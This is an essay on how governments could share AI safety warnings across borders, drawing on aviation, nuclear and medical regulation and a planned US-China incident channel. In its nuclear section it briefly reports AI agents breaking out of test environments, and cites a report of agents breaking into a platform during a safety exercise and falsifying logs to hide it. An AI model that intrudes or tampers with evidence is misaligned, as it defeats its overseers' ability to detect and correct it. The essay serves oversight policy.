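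There is no public evidence that the FAA gave this estimate to foreign regulators at the time. Annex 8 didn't clearly require it to, because the FAA had already sent the instruction it considered necessary. The House committee made the estimate public in December 2019.

On 10 March 2019, 97 days after the date on the assessment, an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed and killed all 157 people on board. The pilots had switched off the electric trim, as the directive advised, but couldn't move the controls enough by hand. They turned the power back on, and MCAS pushed the nose down again.

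If crashes had come at an average rate of one every two years, the chance of at least one within 97 days would have been about 12%. Under the FAA's assumptions the chance was lower, because Boeing had not yet built most of the fleet and the directive should have reduced the risk further. Either the crash was very bad luck or the FAA's estimate was too low. Foreign regulators had only the instruction, which gave them little to question. If they had also seen the figure and its assumptions, they could have asked whether 99 crews in 100 would really cope.

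Other countries grounded the aircraft before the United States did:

| Date in March 2019 | Decisions |
|---|---|
| 11 March | China grounds the aircraft, followed by Indonesia. The FAA tells foreign regulators that it remains airworthy |
| 12 March | Singapore, Australia, Britain and the EU act. The FAA sees no basis for grounding |
| 13 March | Canada grounds the aircraft, then the United States |

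The FAA had more information about the design than any other regulator, but it was among the last to act. It said it was waiting for data that linked the two crashes, and it changed its position after receiving better satellite tracking and evidence from the crash site. Other regulators acted because a new aircraft had crashed twice in less than five months in similar ways. Some may also have had political reasons, since China was in a trade dispute with the United States. But their decision was right on safety grounds, and they could make it without American permission.

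The FAA then invited experts from NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities, including China's and Indonesia's, to review how it had certified the aircraft's flight controls. In October 2019, their Joint Authorities Technical Review found that the FAA had not assessed MCAS as a complete, integrated function, partly because information about it was fragmented. The FAA didn't know enough about the system to judge independently whether Boeing's testing plans were adequate. The review also criticised assumptions about how pilots would react.

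In 2021 Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA's pilot-training group about MCAS. The FAA couldn't tell other countries what it didn't know. A duty on the home state to share AI findings would have the same weakness if the developer could decide what its government learned.

Protected reporting didn't prevent the second crash either. In November 2018 an American captain reported to NASA's scheme that the MAX manual was "inadequate and almost criminally insufficient". The scheme let the captain raise the concern safely, but someone still had to act on it.

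Congress passed a law in December 2020 that requires manufacturers to disclose more about safety-critical systems to the FAA. Foreign regulators also relied less on American approval. EASA refused to delegate its review of the design changes to the FAA and carried out a broader review of its own. The FAA cleared the MAX to fly again on 18 November 2020, but EASA waited another 70 days. China approved the changes in December 2021, and its airlines resumed passenger flights on the MAX in January 2023.

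### What could AI borrow?

Aviation's system of registration would suit warnings about AI models. A safety institute could register its interest in a model when the developer began selling it in the institute's country. The developer's home state would then have to send that institute any finding that required action, however small or distant the country was. Open-weight models would need a wider list of recipients because anyone can run them anywhere.

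The 737 MAX case suggests an addition to Annex 8's rule. If the home state finds a serious risk but relies on a temporary measure, it should disclose its estimate of the risk and the assumptions behind it. For example, CAISSI might decide that a developer's account checks are enough to contain a new hacking capability. It should then give other institutes the test results and the evidence that the checks work. If it only told them to install patches, they would be in the same position as Ethiopia's regulator.

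The duty to warn in Annex 8 to the Chicago Convention mainly concerns aircraft in service. Foreign regulators see unfinished designs when the manufacturer also wants their approval. Aviation is therefore a good precedent for a duty to warn about a model once it is released, but a weaker one for a duty to share every test result before release.

Annex 13's rights for affected states would fill another gap. The country where an aircraft crashes usually has the wreckage, but when an AI agent breaks into a system in another country, that country may have only its own server logs, while the developer holds the agent's instructions and the record of its actions. Australia would have needed that record to investigate the Medicare case properly. Annex 13 already requires any state to provide relevant information when the investigating state asks for it, and an AI version should put the same obligation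 on developers.

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a review of the field, notes recent work that uses incident reporting in nuclear power and aviation to design similar systems for AI accidents and near misses. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, draws on aviation to argue that reports should be separate from questions of liability, and that investigators should be separate from operators and regulators. The EU AI Office would struggle to keep investigators separate from regulators because it is both tester and regulator.

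Aviation's way of protecting those who report safety problems would work better for people than for companies in AI. NASA can hide a pilot's identity by removing the name, because there are hundreds of thousands of other pilots. If an AI institute circulated an anonymous report about a model that had broken into a hardened network in all 12 test runs, most readers would guess the developer. An engineer at that company could still benefit from reporting to a neutral body and being protected from dismissal. The company might deserve leniency for prompt disclosure, but it shouldn't escape liability for the harm just by reporting it.

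### Where the comparison breaks down

In *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem*, Dave, Truong and colleagues (2026) regard aviation's disclosure, audits and incident reporting as a useful precedent, but warn that AI changes quickly and that people disagree more about what to measure than in aviation. Two institutes can get different hacking scores for the same model if they run it with different settings. Aircraft regulators also disagree, but they have established tests for whether a wing is strong enough.

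Those tests took time to develop, and the countries began cooperating before they had reached complete agreement. ICAO adopted Annex 8 in 1949 with plans for a common category of certified aircraft. It abandoned the category in 1956, after failing to agree on performance standards, and adopted broad minimum standards that each country could apply through its own detailed rules. By 1970, officials worried that most of the examples meant to explain those standards dated from 1957. Safety institutes could likewise agree to warn each other before they agree on a common score, if they also send the test conditions.

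The speed of change in AI is a bigger problem. The first 737 flew in 1967, and a warning about an aircraft can remain useful for decades. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra only about ten weeks after GPT-6 Astra. If governments took 60 days to comment on a draft report about one model, its successor would be almost ready. A final report after a year could still explain how an incident happened, but it would come far too late to serve as a warning.

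AI warnings also need more secrecy than aviation warnings. Regulators can publish an instruction to inspect a cracked wing part because it gives hardly anyone a way to cause a crash. Safety institutes could likewise publish advice on what to fix in a computer system, but not the log of a successful attack.

The greatest difference between aviation and frontier AI is that foreign states can refuse an aircraft. The Chicago Convention lets them reject a certificate that doesn't meet the minimum standards, and they control who flies in their airspace. Boeing needs to sell aircraft in Europe and China, so it has a strong reason to give their regulators the evidence they ask for. Most countries have no comparable certificate for frontier models. The EU comes closest to being able to refuse a model, because its AI Act lets the Commission require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose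 model.

Even that power protects a country less than grounding an aircraft does. When China grounded the 737 MAX, Chinese passengers stopped flying on it within hours. If China banned an American AI model, criminals elsewhere could still use it against a Chinese hospital. A ban would give a government some leverage over the developer, but the government would still need to know what the model could do.

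## What does nuclear regulation teach about warning other states?

Governments can't refuse fallout from a foreign reactor the way they can refuse a foreign aircraft, so after the Chernobyl accident they agreed to warn each other when it might be coming. Even the United States and the Soviet Union, which had strong reasons to keep nuclear secrets from each other, considered some information worth reporting to the other side.

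### Chernobyl and the duty to notify

A reactor at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, exploded at 1.23 a.m. on 26 April 1986. The Soviet government told no other country. On the morning of 28 April, a worker set off a radiation alarm at Forsmark, a Swedish nuclear plant about 1,100 kilometres away. The staff first suspected a leak at their own plant. Then other Swedish stations reported similar readings, and scientists used the mix of radioactive elements and the wind direction to work out that a Soviet reactor had failed. Officials in Moscow told Swedish diplomats that they had no information. Soviet television announced the accident that evening, nearly 68 hours after the explosion.

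The delay mattered because some precautions only work early. Farmers can keep radioactive iodine out of milk by not grazing cows on contaminated grass, but half of that iodine decays within eight days, so late advice does little good.

Five months after the accident, governments adopted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident at the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The Soviet Union signed it the same day, and it now has more than 120 parties. Articles 1 and 2 require a state to give notice of an accident that releases radioactive material, or is likely to, if the material has crossed or may cross a border and "could be of radiological safety significance for another State". The duty also covers accidents at private companies under the state's jurisdiction.

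The state must "forthwith" notify the IAEA and any country that may be physically affected, giving the nature, time and location of the accident. It must then promptly send any information it has on the cause, the likely course of events, the amount and composition of the release, the weather, radiation measurements and protective measures. Each party keeps a contact point available at all hours. Recipients may use the information freely unless the sender provided it in confidence.

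The Convention covers any nuclear reactor "wherever located", including one on a submarine or a military base, but its list of facilities and activities does not include nuclear weapons. Article 3 lets states report other nuclear accidents voluntarily, and the five recognised nuclear-weapon states have said they would do so for accidents involving weapons and weapons tests. The Convention does not impose a fine on a state that does not report an accident.

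This is a good model for AI incidents, but it fits capability findings less clearly. A finding resembles a design fault an inspector discovers in a working reactor. No radiation has escaped, but similar reactors abroad may have the same fault. States share that kind of information through other channels, most of them voluntary.

### The channels beside the Convention

| Channel | What it covers | Who can see the information |
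|---|---|---|
| INES, the International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale | How serious an event was | Everyone |
| International Reporting System for Operating Experience | What failed, why, and what others can learn | Participating countries' regulators and experts; the public gets summaries |
| WANO peer reviews | How well a plant is run | The operator and WANO |
| Agreements between regulators | Technical information and early word of serious events | The partner regulator, with limits on marked documents |
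| IAEA safeguards | Whether a state has diverted nuclear material to weapons | IAEA staff who need it and, where necessary, its governing board |

The International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale (INES) runs from 1, an anomaly, to 7, a major accident, and each level is roughly ten times as severe as the one below. The IAEA asks countries to report events at level 2 or above within 24 hours. Early ratings can mislead. Japan first rated the 2011 Fukushima accident at 4, then 5, and raised it to 7 only after a month. The scale also covers events that released no radioactive material, rating them by how many layers of protection failed. An AI scale could rate an incident the same way if an agent broke out of its test environment before anyone stopped it.

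The reporting system, which the IAEA runs with the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency (NEA), grew out of the Three Mile Island accident of March 1979. A valve at the Pennsylvania plant stuck open, and the operators misread their instruments and cut the emergency cooling. Almost the same thing had happened 18 months earlier at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, without serious damage, but the lesson had not reached the operators in Pennsylvania. The IAEA and NEA keep the full reports confidential so that countries will be candid about mistakes. Safety institutes could also exchange findings confidentially, but they would have to do it much faster.

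Nuclear operators founded the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO) in 1989. In its reviews, engineers from other companies watch a plant at work for two or three weeks, then give the operator a confidential report. The company that ran Fukushima was a member, and after the accident there WANO widened its reviews to cover matters such as plant design. AI developers could check each other's test environments in a similar way, but a visitor from a rival company might see something worth copying. This is less of a risk for nuclear plants because those in different countries rarely compete.

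The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission and Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation have an arrangement on civil safety that is separate from the two countries' exchange of weapons information. Agreements of this type typically provide for early notice of serious incidents and government-ordered shutdowns. A similar clause for AI would have given South Korea and the other members of the Network the earlier information about American action against a model that they asked for in July.

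IAEA inspectors learn commercial secrets while checking nuclear material, and standard safeguards agreements forbid the agency from passing these to other states. A country can also require inspectors to study its most sensitive plant designs on its own premises, without taking copies. But the agency may give its 35-country board specific information to the extent the agreement requires, and the board can report a violation to the UN Security Council. A developer might accept similar terms from a safety institute, which would keep the developer's secrets by default but could raise the alarm through a known route.

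### When states kept quiet

In late September and early October 2017, monitoring stations across Europe detected ruthenium-106, a radioactive metal that forms in reactor fuel. No government reported an accident. France's radiation-safety institute ran weather models backwards and traced the release to an area between the Volga and the Urals. In 2019 an international team led by Olivier Masson concluded that the most likely source was Mayak, a Russian plant that reprocesses spent fuel. Russia denied any accident at Mayak, and its officials suggested that the ruthenium came from a satellite that had burned up in the atmosphere.

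The French institute thought a release of that size in France would have required protective measures within a few kilometres of the source. Elsewhere in Europe the concentrations were far too low to harm anybody. So even if Mayak was the source, Russia could have argued that the Convention didn't apply because the release had no safety significance for another state. The country where an accident happens is the first to judge whether it is significant for other states, and may have the strongest reasons not to warn them.

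An explosion at a naval missile range near Nyonoksa, on Russia's White Sea coast, killed five employees of Rosatom, the state nuclear company, on 8 August 2019. Officials in the nearby city of Severodvinsk reported a brief rise in radiation, then removed the statement from their website. Rosatom said two days later that its staff had been working on an isotope power source for a rocket engine. The United States said a nuclear reaction had occurred while Russia was recovering a nuclear-powered cruise missile.

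The difference matters legally because the Convention covers any reactor, arguably including one in a missile, but lists isotope power sources only in space objects. Under either account, Russia had to give notice only if a significant amount of radiation might cross a border. In the days after the explosion, several Russian stations in the global network that monitors for nuclear tests stopped transmitting radiation data, though stations elsewhere recorded the blast.

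### Detection without permission

Other countries discovered the Chernobyl and ruthenium releases with their own instruments. A government that expects to be found out has less to gain from silence. If it considers only its own interests, it will report when

*p* × *C* > *R*

where *p* is the chance that others detect the event and trace it to that government, *C* is the extra damage from being caught hiding it, and *R* is the cost of reporting it. If *C* is five times *R*, reporting pays whenever *p* exceeds 20%. In the ruthenium case, other countries were certain to detect the release but couldn't prove where it came from, so denial cost Russia little.

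AI has no full equivalent of the air monitoring that let Sweden detect fallout from Chernobyl without a Soviet warning. Once a model is on sale, any institute can buy access and measure its capabilities. But the developer may have kept the strongest version for itself, and safeguards can make the public version look less capable than it is.

Incidents are easier to spot, since the victim has server logs. Governments could also set up decoy systems that no legitimate user would visit, and share records of what enters them. But unlike nuclear fallout, AI agents can tamper with the evidence used to detect them. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* reports that nearly 700 agents built on OpenAI models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise, and tried to conceal their activity by falsifying logs.

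Training a frontier model is also hard to hide. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield estimates that the largest training run possible by 2030 would need about five gigawatts, as much as a city of a million people. Only one to three companies carry out many of the steps in the AI chip supply chain, while each type of equipment that can serve both civil and military nuclear programmes has six to 59 manufacturers. He proposes that auditors check data centres against companies' notices of planned training runs. They could send a mathematical challenge to randomly chosen chips. A late answer would suggest that the chip was busy with an undeclared run, without revealing what it was computing.

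A foreign government could learn from such checks that a large model was on the way, but not whether it could hack into a bank. Belfield acknowledges that the checks would also work less well if developers learned to train strong models with less computing power or across many sites. So *p* is still low for a secret capability, though it is much higher for an agent that has broken into somebody else's network.

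### How rivals warn each other

In September 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up Nuclear Risk Reduction Centres in Washington and Moscow. The centres opened the following April, connected by a direct satellite link for written messages and images. Their staff pass on notices that the two governments have agreed to send, which leaves the leaders' hotline free for emergencies.

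One of the centres' main jobs comes from an agreement of May 1988, under which each side must tell the other at least 24 hours before it launches an intercontinental or submarine-launched ballistic missile. The notice gives the planned date, the launch area and the area of impact. For a launch from a submarine, it need only name the sea or the quarter of an ocean from which the missile will come, so the other side can recognise a test without learning enough to find the submarine.

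Each side would probably have seen the other's launches anyway, so giving notice revealed little, and it reduced the chance that either would mistake a test for an attack. When Russia suspended its last arms-control treaty with the United States in 2023, it said it would continue to give notice of launches under the 1988 agreement.

A notice also has to reach the people who need it. In January 1995, Norway launched a scientific rocket after telling Russia and other countries in advance, but the message never got to the Russian radar crews. They reported a possible missile, and officers brought President Yeltsin the case he could use to authorise a nuclear strike.

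### The US-China incident channel

American and Chinese officials discussed a formal way to communicate about AI risks before their leaders met in September 2026, according to Arab 48's *واشنطن وبكين تفتحان قناة اتصال لحوادث "الذكاء الفائق"* (2026). These risks included agents that behave in uncontrolled ways and cyberattacks by non-state groups. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and China's vice-premier, He Lifeng, led the talks.

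After Xi Jinping's visit to Washington, the White House released a fact sheet, quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), that described a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with another exchange by November. The two countries also agreed to create "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) pointed out that the fact sheet gave no starting date for the channel and did not explain which incidents would count or what each side would have to disclose.

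China confirmed the substance but used its own wording. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reported that China's foreign ministry described a communication mechanism for "artificial intelligence-related incidents" and a dialogue in November. A Chinese spokesperson said Beijing respected the American wording. Two days later, Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026) reported that the ministry referred to an "inter-governmental dialogue on AI" and said the UN should remain the main channel for governing AI.

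President Trump told reporters that America led by at least a year and said, "I'm not looking to open it up". An incident channel is compatible with his reluctance to share, because it doesn't oblige either country to reveal what its best models can do.

In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said the channel should let either side promptly warn the other about serious incidents. He also expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. The only detailed account of these remarks is *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state news agency Sputnik. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) also mentions the prompt warnings, and reports that neither government had explained who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

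Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in mid-November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in major military decisions, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* found no mention of this in any written statement. That month the United States also restricted Chinese companies' remote access to advanced AI chips, and Beijing called the restriction "economic coercion".

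The next round of the dialogue was due on 27 November, according to *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a report from the Taiwanese news group UDN. By early December neither government appeared to have published an account of it, so it isn't clear whether the meeting took place. There is also no public sign that the incident channel is working. Trump and Xi were due to meet in Miami later in December.

VOA's interviews with experts suggest that the two sides still have to settle which incidents would trigger a warning. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thinks a likely trigger would be an agent gaining unauthorised access to a system in either country. For that to work, each government would first need to make its own companies report serious incidents. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects a higher threshold, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital.

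The launch agreement shows that a useful notice can contain very little. Suppose an agent from a Chinese company enters the network of an Ohio hospital. China could say when the agent got in, which machines it reached, what it changed and whether it had stopped. It could also supply traces that would help the hospital find and remove the agent. It wouldn't need to name the model or explain how the company trained it. The Americans could then treat the break-in as an accident, but would still want to check the account against the hospital's logs.

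Technical staff may need practice before they can do this in a crisis. *Before the first AI crisis*, a commentary by Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), calls in its title for "a habit of talking" between Washington and Beijing. But politics has interrupted such talks before. China and the United States agreed in 1998 to hold regular military talks on accidents at sea and in the air. The meetings stopped in August 2022, after the speaker of the US House of Representatives visited Taiwan, and resumed in April 2024, according to UA.News' *US and China agree on agenda for maritime working groups in 2027*.

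Military contacts have grown again since then. Officials held talks on crisis communications in Washington on 2 and 3 November and on maritime safety in Shanghai later in the month. But a memorandum on preventing accidents has progressed slowly, partly because US officials disagree about it, according to The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026). An AI channel that closed whenever relations worsened would be unavailable when a misunderstanding was most dangerous.

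### How far does the nuclear analogy go?

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* reviews 43 works that draw on nuclear history for lessons about AI. Researchers usually justify the comparison by citing the scale of the possible harm and the civil and military uses of both technologies. Harm from either can also cross borders, and governments are tempted to keep secrets about both.

The works in the review are mostly discouraging about secrecy. In one, Toby Ord notes that Soviet spies got past the security of the American bomb project, and he expects key ideas about AI to leak even from laboratories guarded as closely. Others warn that secrecy can damage the trust on which cooperation depends. If Ord is right, withholding a finding may slow a rival less than governments hope, while still leaving allies unprepared.

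Jeffrey Ding's work on nuclear safety cooperation, also in the review, is a more practical guide. He studied American efforts to share safety technology with the Soviet Union, Russia and China, and found that more complex technologies required closer technical cooperation and more trust, because each side risked exposing sensitive information. By that reasoning, the United States and China could fairly soon exchange rules for keeping test logs. Explaining how a safeguard stops a model from helping to build a weapon would be much harder, since the explanation might help somebody bypass it.

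One reason the nuclear analogy breaks down for software is that software is easy to copy. The Convention can direct warnings to the countries that may be physically affected, because fallout travels with the wind and becomes less concentrated as it spreads. Stolen model weights can reach any country within hours and work just as well there. A state that loses them would have to warn every other country, and would have no way to know when the danger had passed.

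An AI capability also has no physical signature. Until somebody uses it, nothing like the alarm at Forsmark will prompt other states to question the home state. Mauricio Baker, whose work the review discusses, thinks verification could become manageable if inspectors concentrate on chips. Others in the review reply that chips are harder to detect than radioactive material, and that controls on chips can't undo the release of a model's weights.

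Politics may be a bigger obstacle than detection. In 1946 the United States proposed international control of atomic energy under the Baruch Plan, and the Soviet Union rejected it as an attempt to preserve American dominance. China may view an AI agreement the same way if it comes from a US president who boasts of his country's lead. A promise to report accidents is less demanding, because neither side has to give up an advantage.

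But the Soviet Union signed such a promise only after the Chernobyl accident, which other countries had detected for themselves. AI has not yet had a comparable accident, and governments can decide what a warning should contain before one happens. The review cites a proposal that developers settle in advance which events they must report, and the United States and China could likewise agree on which events to report through their channel.

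## What does medical regulation teach about sharing confidential findings?

The United States and China have yet to settle which AI incidents would trigger a warning. Governments settled a similar issue for disease outbreaks in 2005, when they agreed on a four-question test. Unlike AI institutes, medicine regulators also have experience giving companies' secrets to foreign governments. They do this regularly, sometimes without the company's consent.

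### The power to share a company's secrets

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sees drug makers' unpublished trial results and manufacturing details. Some of this would help the European Medicines Agency (EMA), which evaluates medicines for the EU. But federal regulations give foreign officials no more right to the FDA's files than any member of the public, unless an exception applies (eCFR). The main exception dates from 1993, according to the FDA's *Public Information; Communications With State and Foreign Government Officials* (1998).

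The exception covers confidential commercial information, such as unpublished safety data. The foreign regulator must first explain in writing what legal authority it has to keep the information from the public. It must also promise not to disclose it unless the company agrees or the FDA confirms that it is no longer confidential. Regulators call this a confidentiality commitment. The FDA must then find that at least one of three conditions applies:

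- The company has agreed in writing.
- Public health would benefit if the foreign government had the information.
- A visiting foreign scientist will use it at the FDA's offices in a joint review, has signed a promise of secrecy and has no disqualifying financial interest in the industry.

The second condition is the most useful because it lets the FDA warn a foreign regulator about a dangerous drug even if the manufacturer objects.

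The 1993 exception did not cover trade secrets about manufacturing. Foreign officials other than visiting scientists could see these only with the company's written permission. The FDA therefore blacked them out of its factory inspection reports, while European regulators sent the FDA complete ones. The redacted reports were of limited use to the Europeans, according to FDA Law Blog's *Another Brick in the Wall*. For example, if an American inspector found that a factory was sterilising vials badly, a redaction might hide the temperature a European regulator needed to judge how serious the fault was.

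Congress changed this in 2012. Under the statute on govinfo, the head of the FDA can certify that a foreign government has the legal authority and "demonstrated ability" to protect trade secrets. Once that government has signed a written agreement, the FDA may send it unredacted inspection reports, provided that the foreign government could have obtained the information itself and will use it only for civil regulation. The FDA may share other trade secrets only if it has reasonable grounds to believe that a drug has a "reasonable probability" of causing death or serious harm, and only for an investigation or to alert the foreign government that it may need one.

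The same law lets the FDA refuse freedom-of-information requests for certain drug information that a foreign government supplied in confidence. This protection lasts 36 months unless the two sides agree on a different period. Congress and the courts can still demand the information.

The EMA and the European Commission's health department signed a new commitment in August 2017. In the text published by the FDA, they promise to rely in good faith on the exceptions to disclosure in EU law when anyone requests the FDA's information, and to tell the FDA if a court or parliament tries to obtain it. The commitment isn't legally binding, but it includes a warning that public disclosure could seriously jeopardise further cooperation. Brennan (2017) explained in *EMA and FDA to Begin Sharing Commercially Confidential Information* that the FDA also had to sign a separate agreement with each EU country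 before that country could see unredacted reports.

Like most security agreements, a confidentiality commitment "never requires" either side to share anything, according to FDA's *Confidentiality Commitments*.

### Trusting each other's inspections

American and European inspectors sometimes visited the same drug factory in the same year, even if it had a good record. The US and the EU signed an agreement in 1998 to rely on each other's inspections, but never fully implemented the part on medicines. They tried again in 2014, and this time the FDA checked every national inspectorate in the EU.

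FDA staff watched the EU audit each national inspectorate against 78 indicators. They then examined its conflict-of-interest rules, training records and sample reports, according to FDA's *U.S.-EU Mutual Recognition Agreement* (2023). The EU assessed the FDA in return. The first recognitions took effect on 1 November 2017. The FDA recognised the last inspectorate for human medicines, Slovakia's, on 11 July 2019, 21 years after the original agreement. Work on veterinary medicines did not finish until 29 May 2026, and the arrangement still excludes human vaccines, according to EMA's *Questions & Answers on the impact of Mutual Recognition Agreement* (2026).

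*Measuring the Impact of the Pharmaceutical Annex* (Abdoo, 2019) reports that by December 2019 the FDA had deferred 157 inspections in the EU after reading its partners' reports. In the year to September 2025 it recognised 392 routine inspections by foreign authorities, 368 of them at sites in the EU and 24 in Britain, according to the FDA's *Annual Report on Inspections of Establishments*. The figure of 392 is harder to interpret because a recognised inspection doesn't always replace an American one. The FDA's *Report on the State of Pharmaceutical Quality*, which covers a narrower range of products, counts only 61 partner inspections for the same year.

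Some duplication remains. *More FDA Inspections again*, a trade article, describes an industry survey in which FDA inspections in the EU rose in 2023. About three-quarters were of a kind the agreement covers. Some may have been visits postponed during the pandemic. Either side can choose to inspect for itself. The two regulators have agreed to trust each other's facts, which is easier than agreeing on a response, and they can still take different action on the same report.

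### Reviewing a cancer drug together

Project Orbis, which the FDA started in 2019, lets regulators share confidential information about cancer drugs that they have not yet approved. The other members are Australia, Brazil, Canada, Israel, Japan, Singapore, Switzerland and Britain. A company applies to several of them at about the same time and signs a separate letter for each agency, authorising the FDA to share the company's data with it, according to the FDA's *Project Orbis*.

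The regulators can then attend the FDA's internal review meetings and its meetings with the company. An FDA official stressed that the agency still does its entire review itself. The FDA benefits because its reviewers hear independent opinions before they make up their minds. Each country decides separately, so a drug may be approved in the United States months earlier than in Australia, or in only one of the two countries.

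The regulators granted 38 approvals in the first year, eight of them in Canada, according to the law firm Smart & Biggar. *Project Orbis Impact* (2026), an article from the software company IntuitionLabs, reports that the project had handled 633 submissions for 79 products by mid-2025, and that joint review cut the gap between submissions to 33 days and gave patients access 2.6 months sooner. However, companies put forward drugs they expect to do well, and those might have moved through review quickly anyway.

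Project Orbis depends on companies' consent and on regulators having enough staff. Many agencies can't keep up with the FDA's meetings, so they wait for its decision and use the finished review. *FDA notes “continued growth” of Orbis collaborative review program* (Eglovitch, 2023) reported that the EMA planned to join only as an observer. Pink Sheet's *Project Orbis Nears 30 Approvals In Oncology; Could China Be Added?* suggested that political tensions and confidentiality issues were keeping China out.

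Approval doesn't guarantee that patients get the drug either. In one study of 18 Orbis drugs that Britain had approved, only six were routinely available in England and 13 in Scotland, according to IntuitionLabs.

### Side effects that appear later

Thalidomide, a sedative that many women took for morning sickness, went on sale in West Germany in 1957. It caused severe birth defects in more than 10,000 babies worldwide. The manufacturer withdrew it from West Germany in late November 1961, after a doctor there had linked it to the defects, but it remained on sale in Canada until March 1962 and in Japan until September 1962. The United States had never approved it, because an FDA reviewer, Frances Kelsey, kept asking for better evidence of safety.

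In response, the World Health Organization (WHO) began an international monitoring programme in 1968 with ten countries. More than 150 now take part. They send reports of suspected side effects, without patients' names, to a database in Uppsala, Sweden, which holds more than 40 million. A single report is weak evidence that a drug caused harm, since the patient might have fallen ill anyway. Analysts therefore look for combinations of drug and symptom that occur more often than they would by chance.

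For example, suppose 10,000 of 40 million reports mention a particular drug and 40,000 mention liver failure. If the two were unrelated, about 10 reports would mention both (10,000 × 40,000 ÷ 40 million). The Uppsala centre compares the observed number *O* with the expected number *E*, using

log₂[(*O* + 0.5) ÷ (*E* + 0.5)]

If 40 reports mention both, the result is about 1.9, so the combination appears nearly four times as often as expected. That would justify an investigation, but it would not show that the drug caused the liver failure. Doctors may have reported more cases because of a newspaper story, or prescribed the drug mainly to people who were already ill.

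Safety institutes could pool minor events in a similar way. An agent that tries a forbidden network connection once may have hit a software fault. If six institutes each see the same model do it once, pooling their reports would show a pattern that none of them could have found alone.

Medical-device regulators exchange fewer but more serious reports. A regulator can use the International Medical Device Regulators Forum to alert others to a device problem that may threaten patients in their countries. Public reports go to all participating authorities, but only those that have accepted the scheme's confidentiality rules can receive confidential ones. A regulator can therefore warn these authorities about a faulty pacemaker before finishing its investigation.

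Information from small countries can protect large ones. In 2022 and 2023, children in The Gambia, Indonesia and Uzbekistan died after taking medicines that contained toxic industrial solvents. In response, the FDA revised its guidance for manufacturers. It later tested more than 160 cough, cold and allergy products on the US market and found none with unsafe levels of the solvents. A network of AI safety institutes in which only the richest members sent warnings would miss reports like these.

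### When must a country report an outbreak?

The International Health Regulations, a treaty with 196 parties, require a country to report certain events to the WHO. Smallpox, SARS, wild polio and new types of human influenza always count. For anything else, health officials answer four questions:

1. Is the public health impact serious?
2. Is the event unusual or unexpected?
3. Is there a significant risk that it will spread internationally?
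4. Is there a significant risk of restrictions on international travel or trade?

If at least two answers are yes, the country must notify the WHO within 24 hours of the assessment. National officials have 48 hours to assess an urgent report after they receive it, so the WHO should hear within three days. A country without enough information to answer can consult the WHO confidentially.

The test is short enough to use in a crisis, and officials don't need to know what caused the outbreak. A cluster of unexplained pneumonia can qualify before anyone has identified a virus. But the government answers the test's questions itself, even when the answers could embarrass it. The WHO first learned of the Wuhan outbreak on 31 December 2019, when its China office noticed a statement on a local health commission's website. The treaty lets the WHO use such sources and ask the government to verify them,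 and the government must give an initial reply within 24 hours.

### Punished for reporting

South Africa followed the rules in November 2021. Its scientists found a heavily mutated form of the coronavirus, later named Omicron, and the country reported it to the WHO on 24 November. The next evening Britain announced a ban on flights from South Africa and five of its neighbours. Dozens of other countries also imposed travel restrictions. The United States barred most travellers from eight southern African countries on 29 November and kept the ban until the end of December.

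The Dutch authorities then found Omicron in samples taken on 19 and 23 November, before South Africa reported the variant. South Africa had detected Omicron quickly, but that didn't mean the variant had started there or was spreading only there. The country's foreign ministry compared the bans to punishing South Africa for its skill in genetic sequencing. Scientists there warned that the loss of flights was delaying their laboratory supplies.

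Governments had some reason to try to slow Omicron, since nobody yet knew how dangerous it was. But bans aimed at southern Africa could do little about a variant that was already in the Netherlands. The health regulations require extra restrictions to have a scientific basis and to be no harsher than necessary. A country that significantly disrupts travel must send the WHO its reasons within 48 hours, but faces no fine if the reasons are poor.

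The fourth question in the test makes the problem worse, because a country is more likely to have to report an outbreak when it expects others to restrict travel or trade in response. A health minister may therefore wait for another laboratory result before reporting the next outbreak.

AI has a similar problem. A developer that lets an institute test its model may lose customers over the result, while a rival that refuses testing avoids that risk. An institute's government might also fear that foreign countries would block its companies' products. To reduce that fear, institutes could agree that any restriction based on a confidential warning must match the risk, come with written reasons within 48 hours, and lapse after 30 days unless the country renews it. This agreement would be hard to enforce, but it would make an excessive ban easier to criticise.

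### Adapting the medical rules to AI

An institute such as CAISI would benefit from a standing authority to disclose like the FDA's. Congress could let it send non-public findings to foreign institutes it had certified, without a new decision for each model. The law could treat scores and test conditions like confidential commercial information, and apply the stricter rules only to elicitation methods and details of how safeguards work. The US experience suggests governments should start soon, since 24 years passed between the FDA's first sharing rule and the agreement that gave Europe unredacted reports. The EU already has a basic version of this power in Article 78 of its AI Act.

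Mutual recognition would take longer. The FDA spent about five years checking inspectorates that already followed common EU rules, and AI tests change much faster than factory standards. Institutes could begin with automated tests, for which the Network has published guidance, and leave tests of agents until later.

Shared review with separate decisions could start sooner. CAISSI could invite British and Canadian testers to its briefings with a developer and give them the same logs. The United States could still test a model first and reach its own conclusion, but its partners would no longer have to wait for it to finish. At least one partner should also run some of its own tests, in case the shared logs are misleading. Reviews would have to be much faster than in medicine, since UK AISI had four days with GPT-6.2 Astra.

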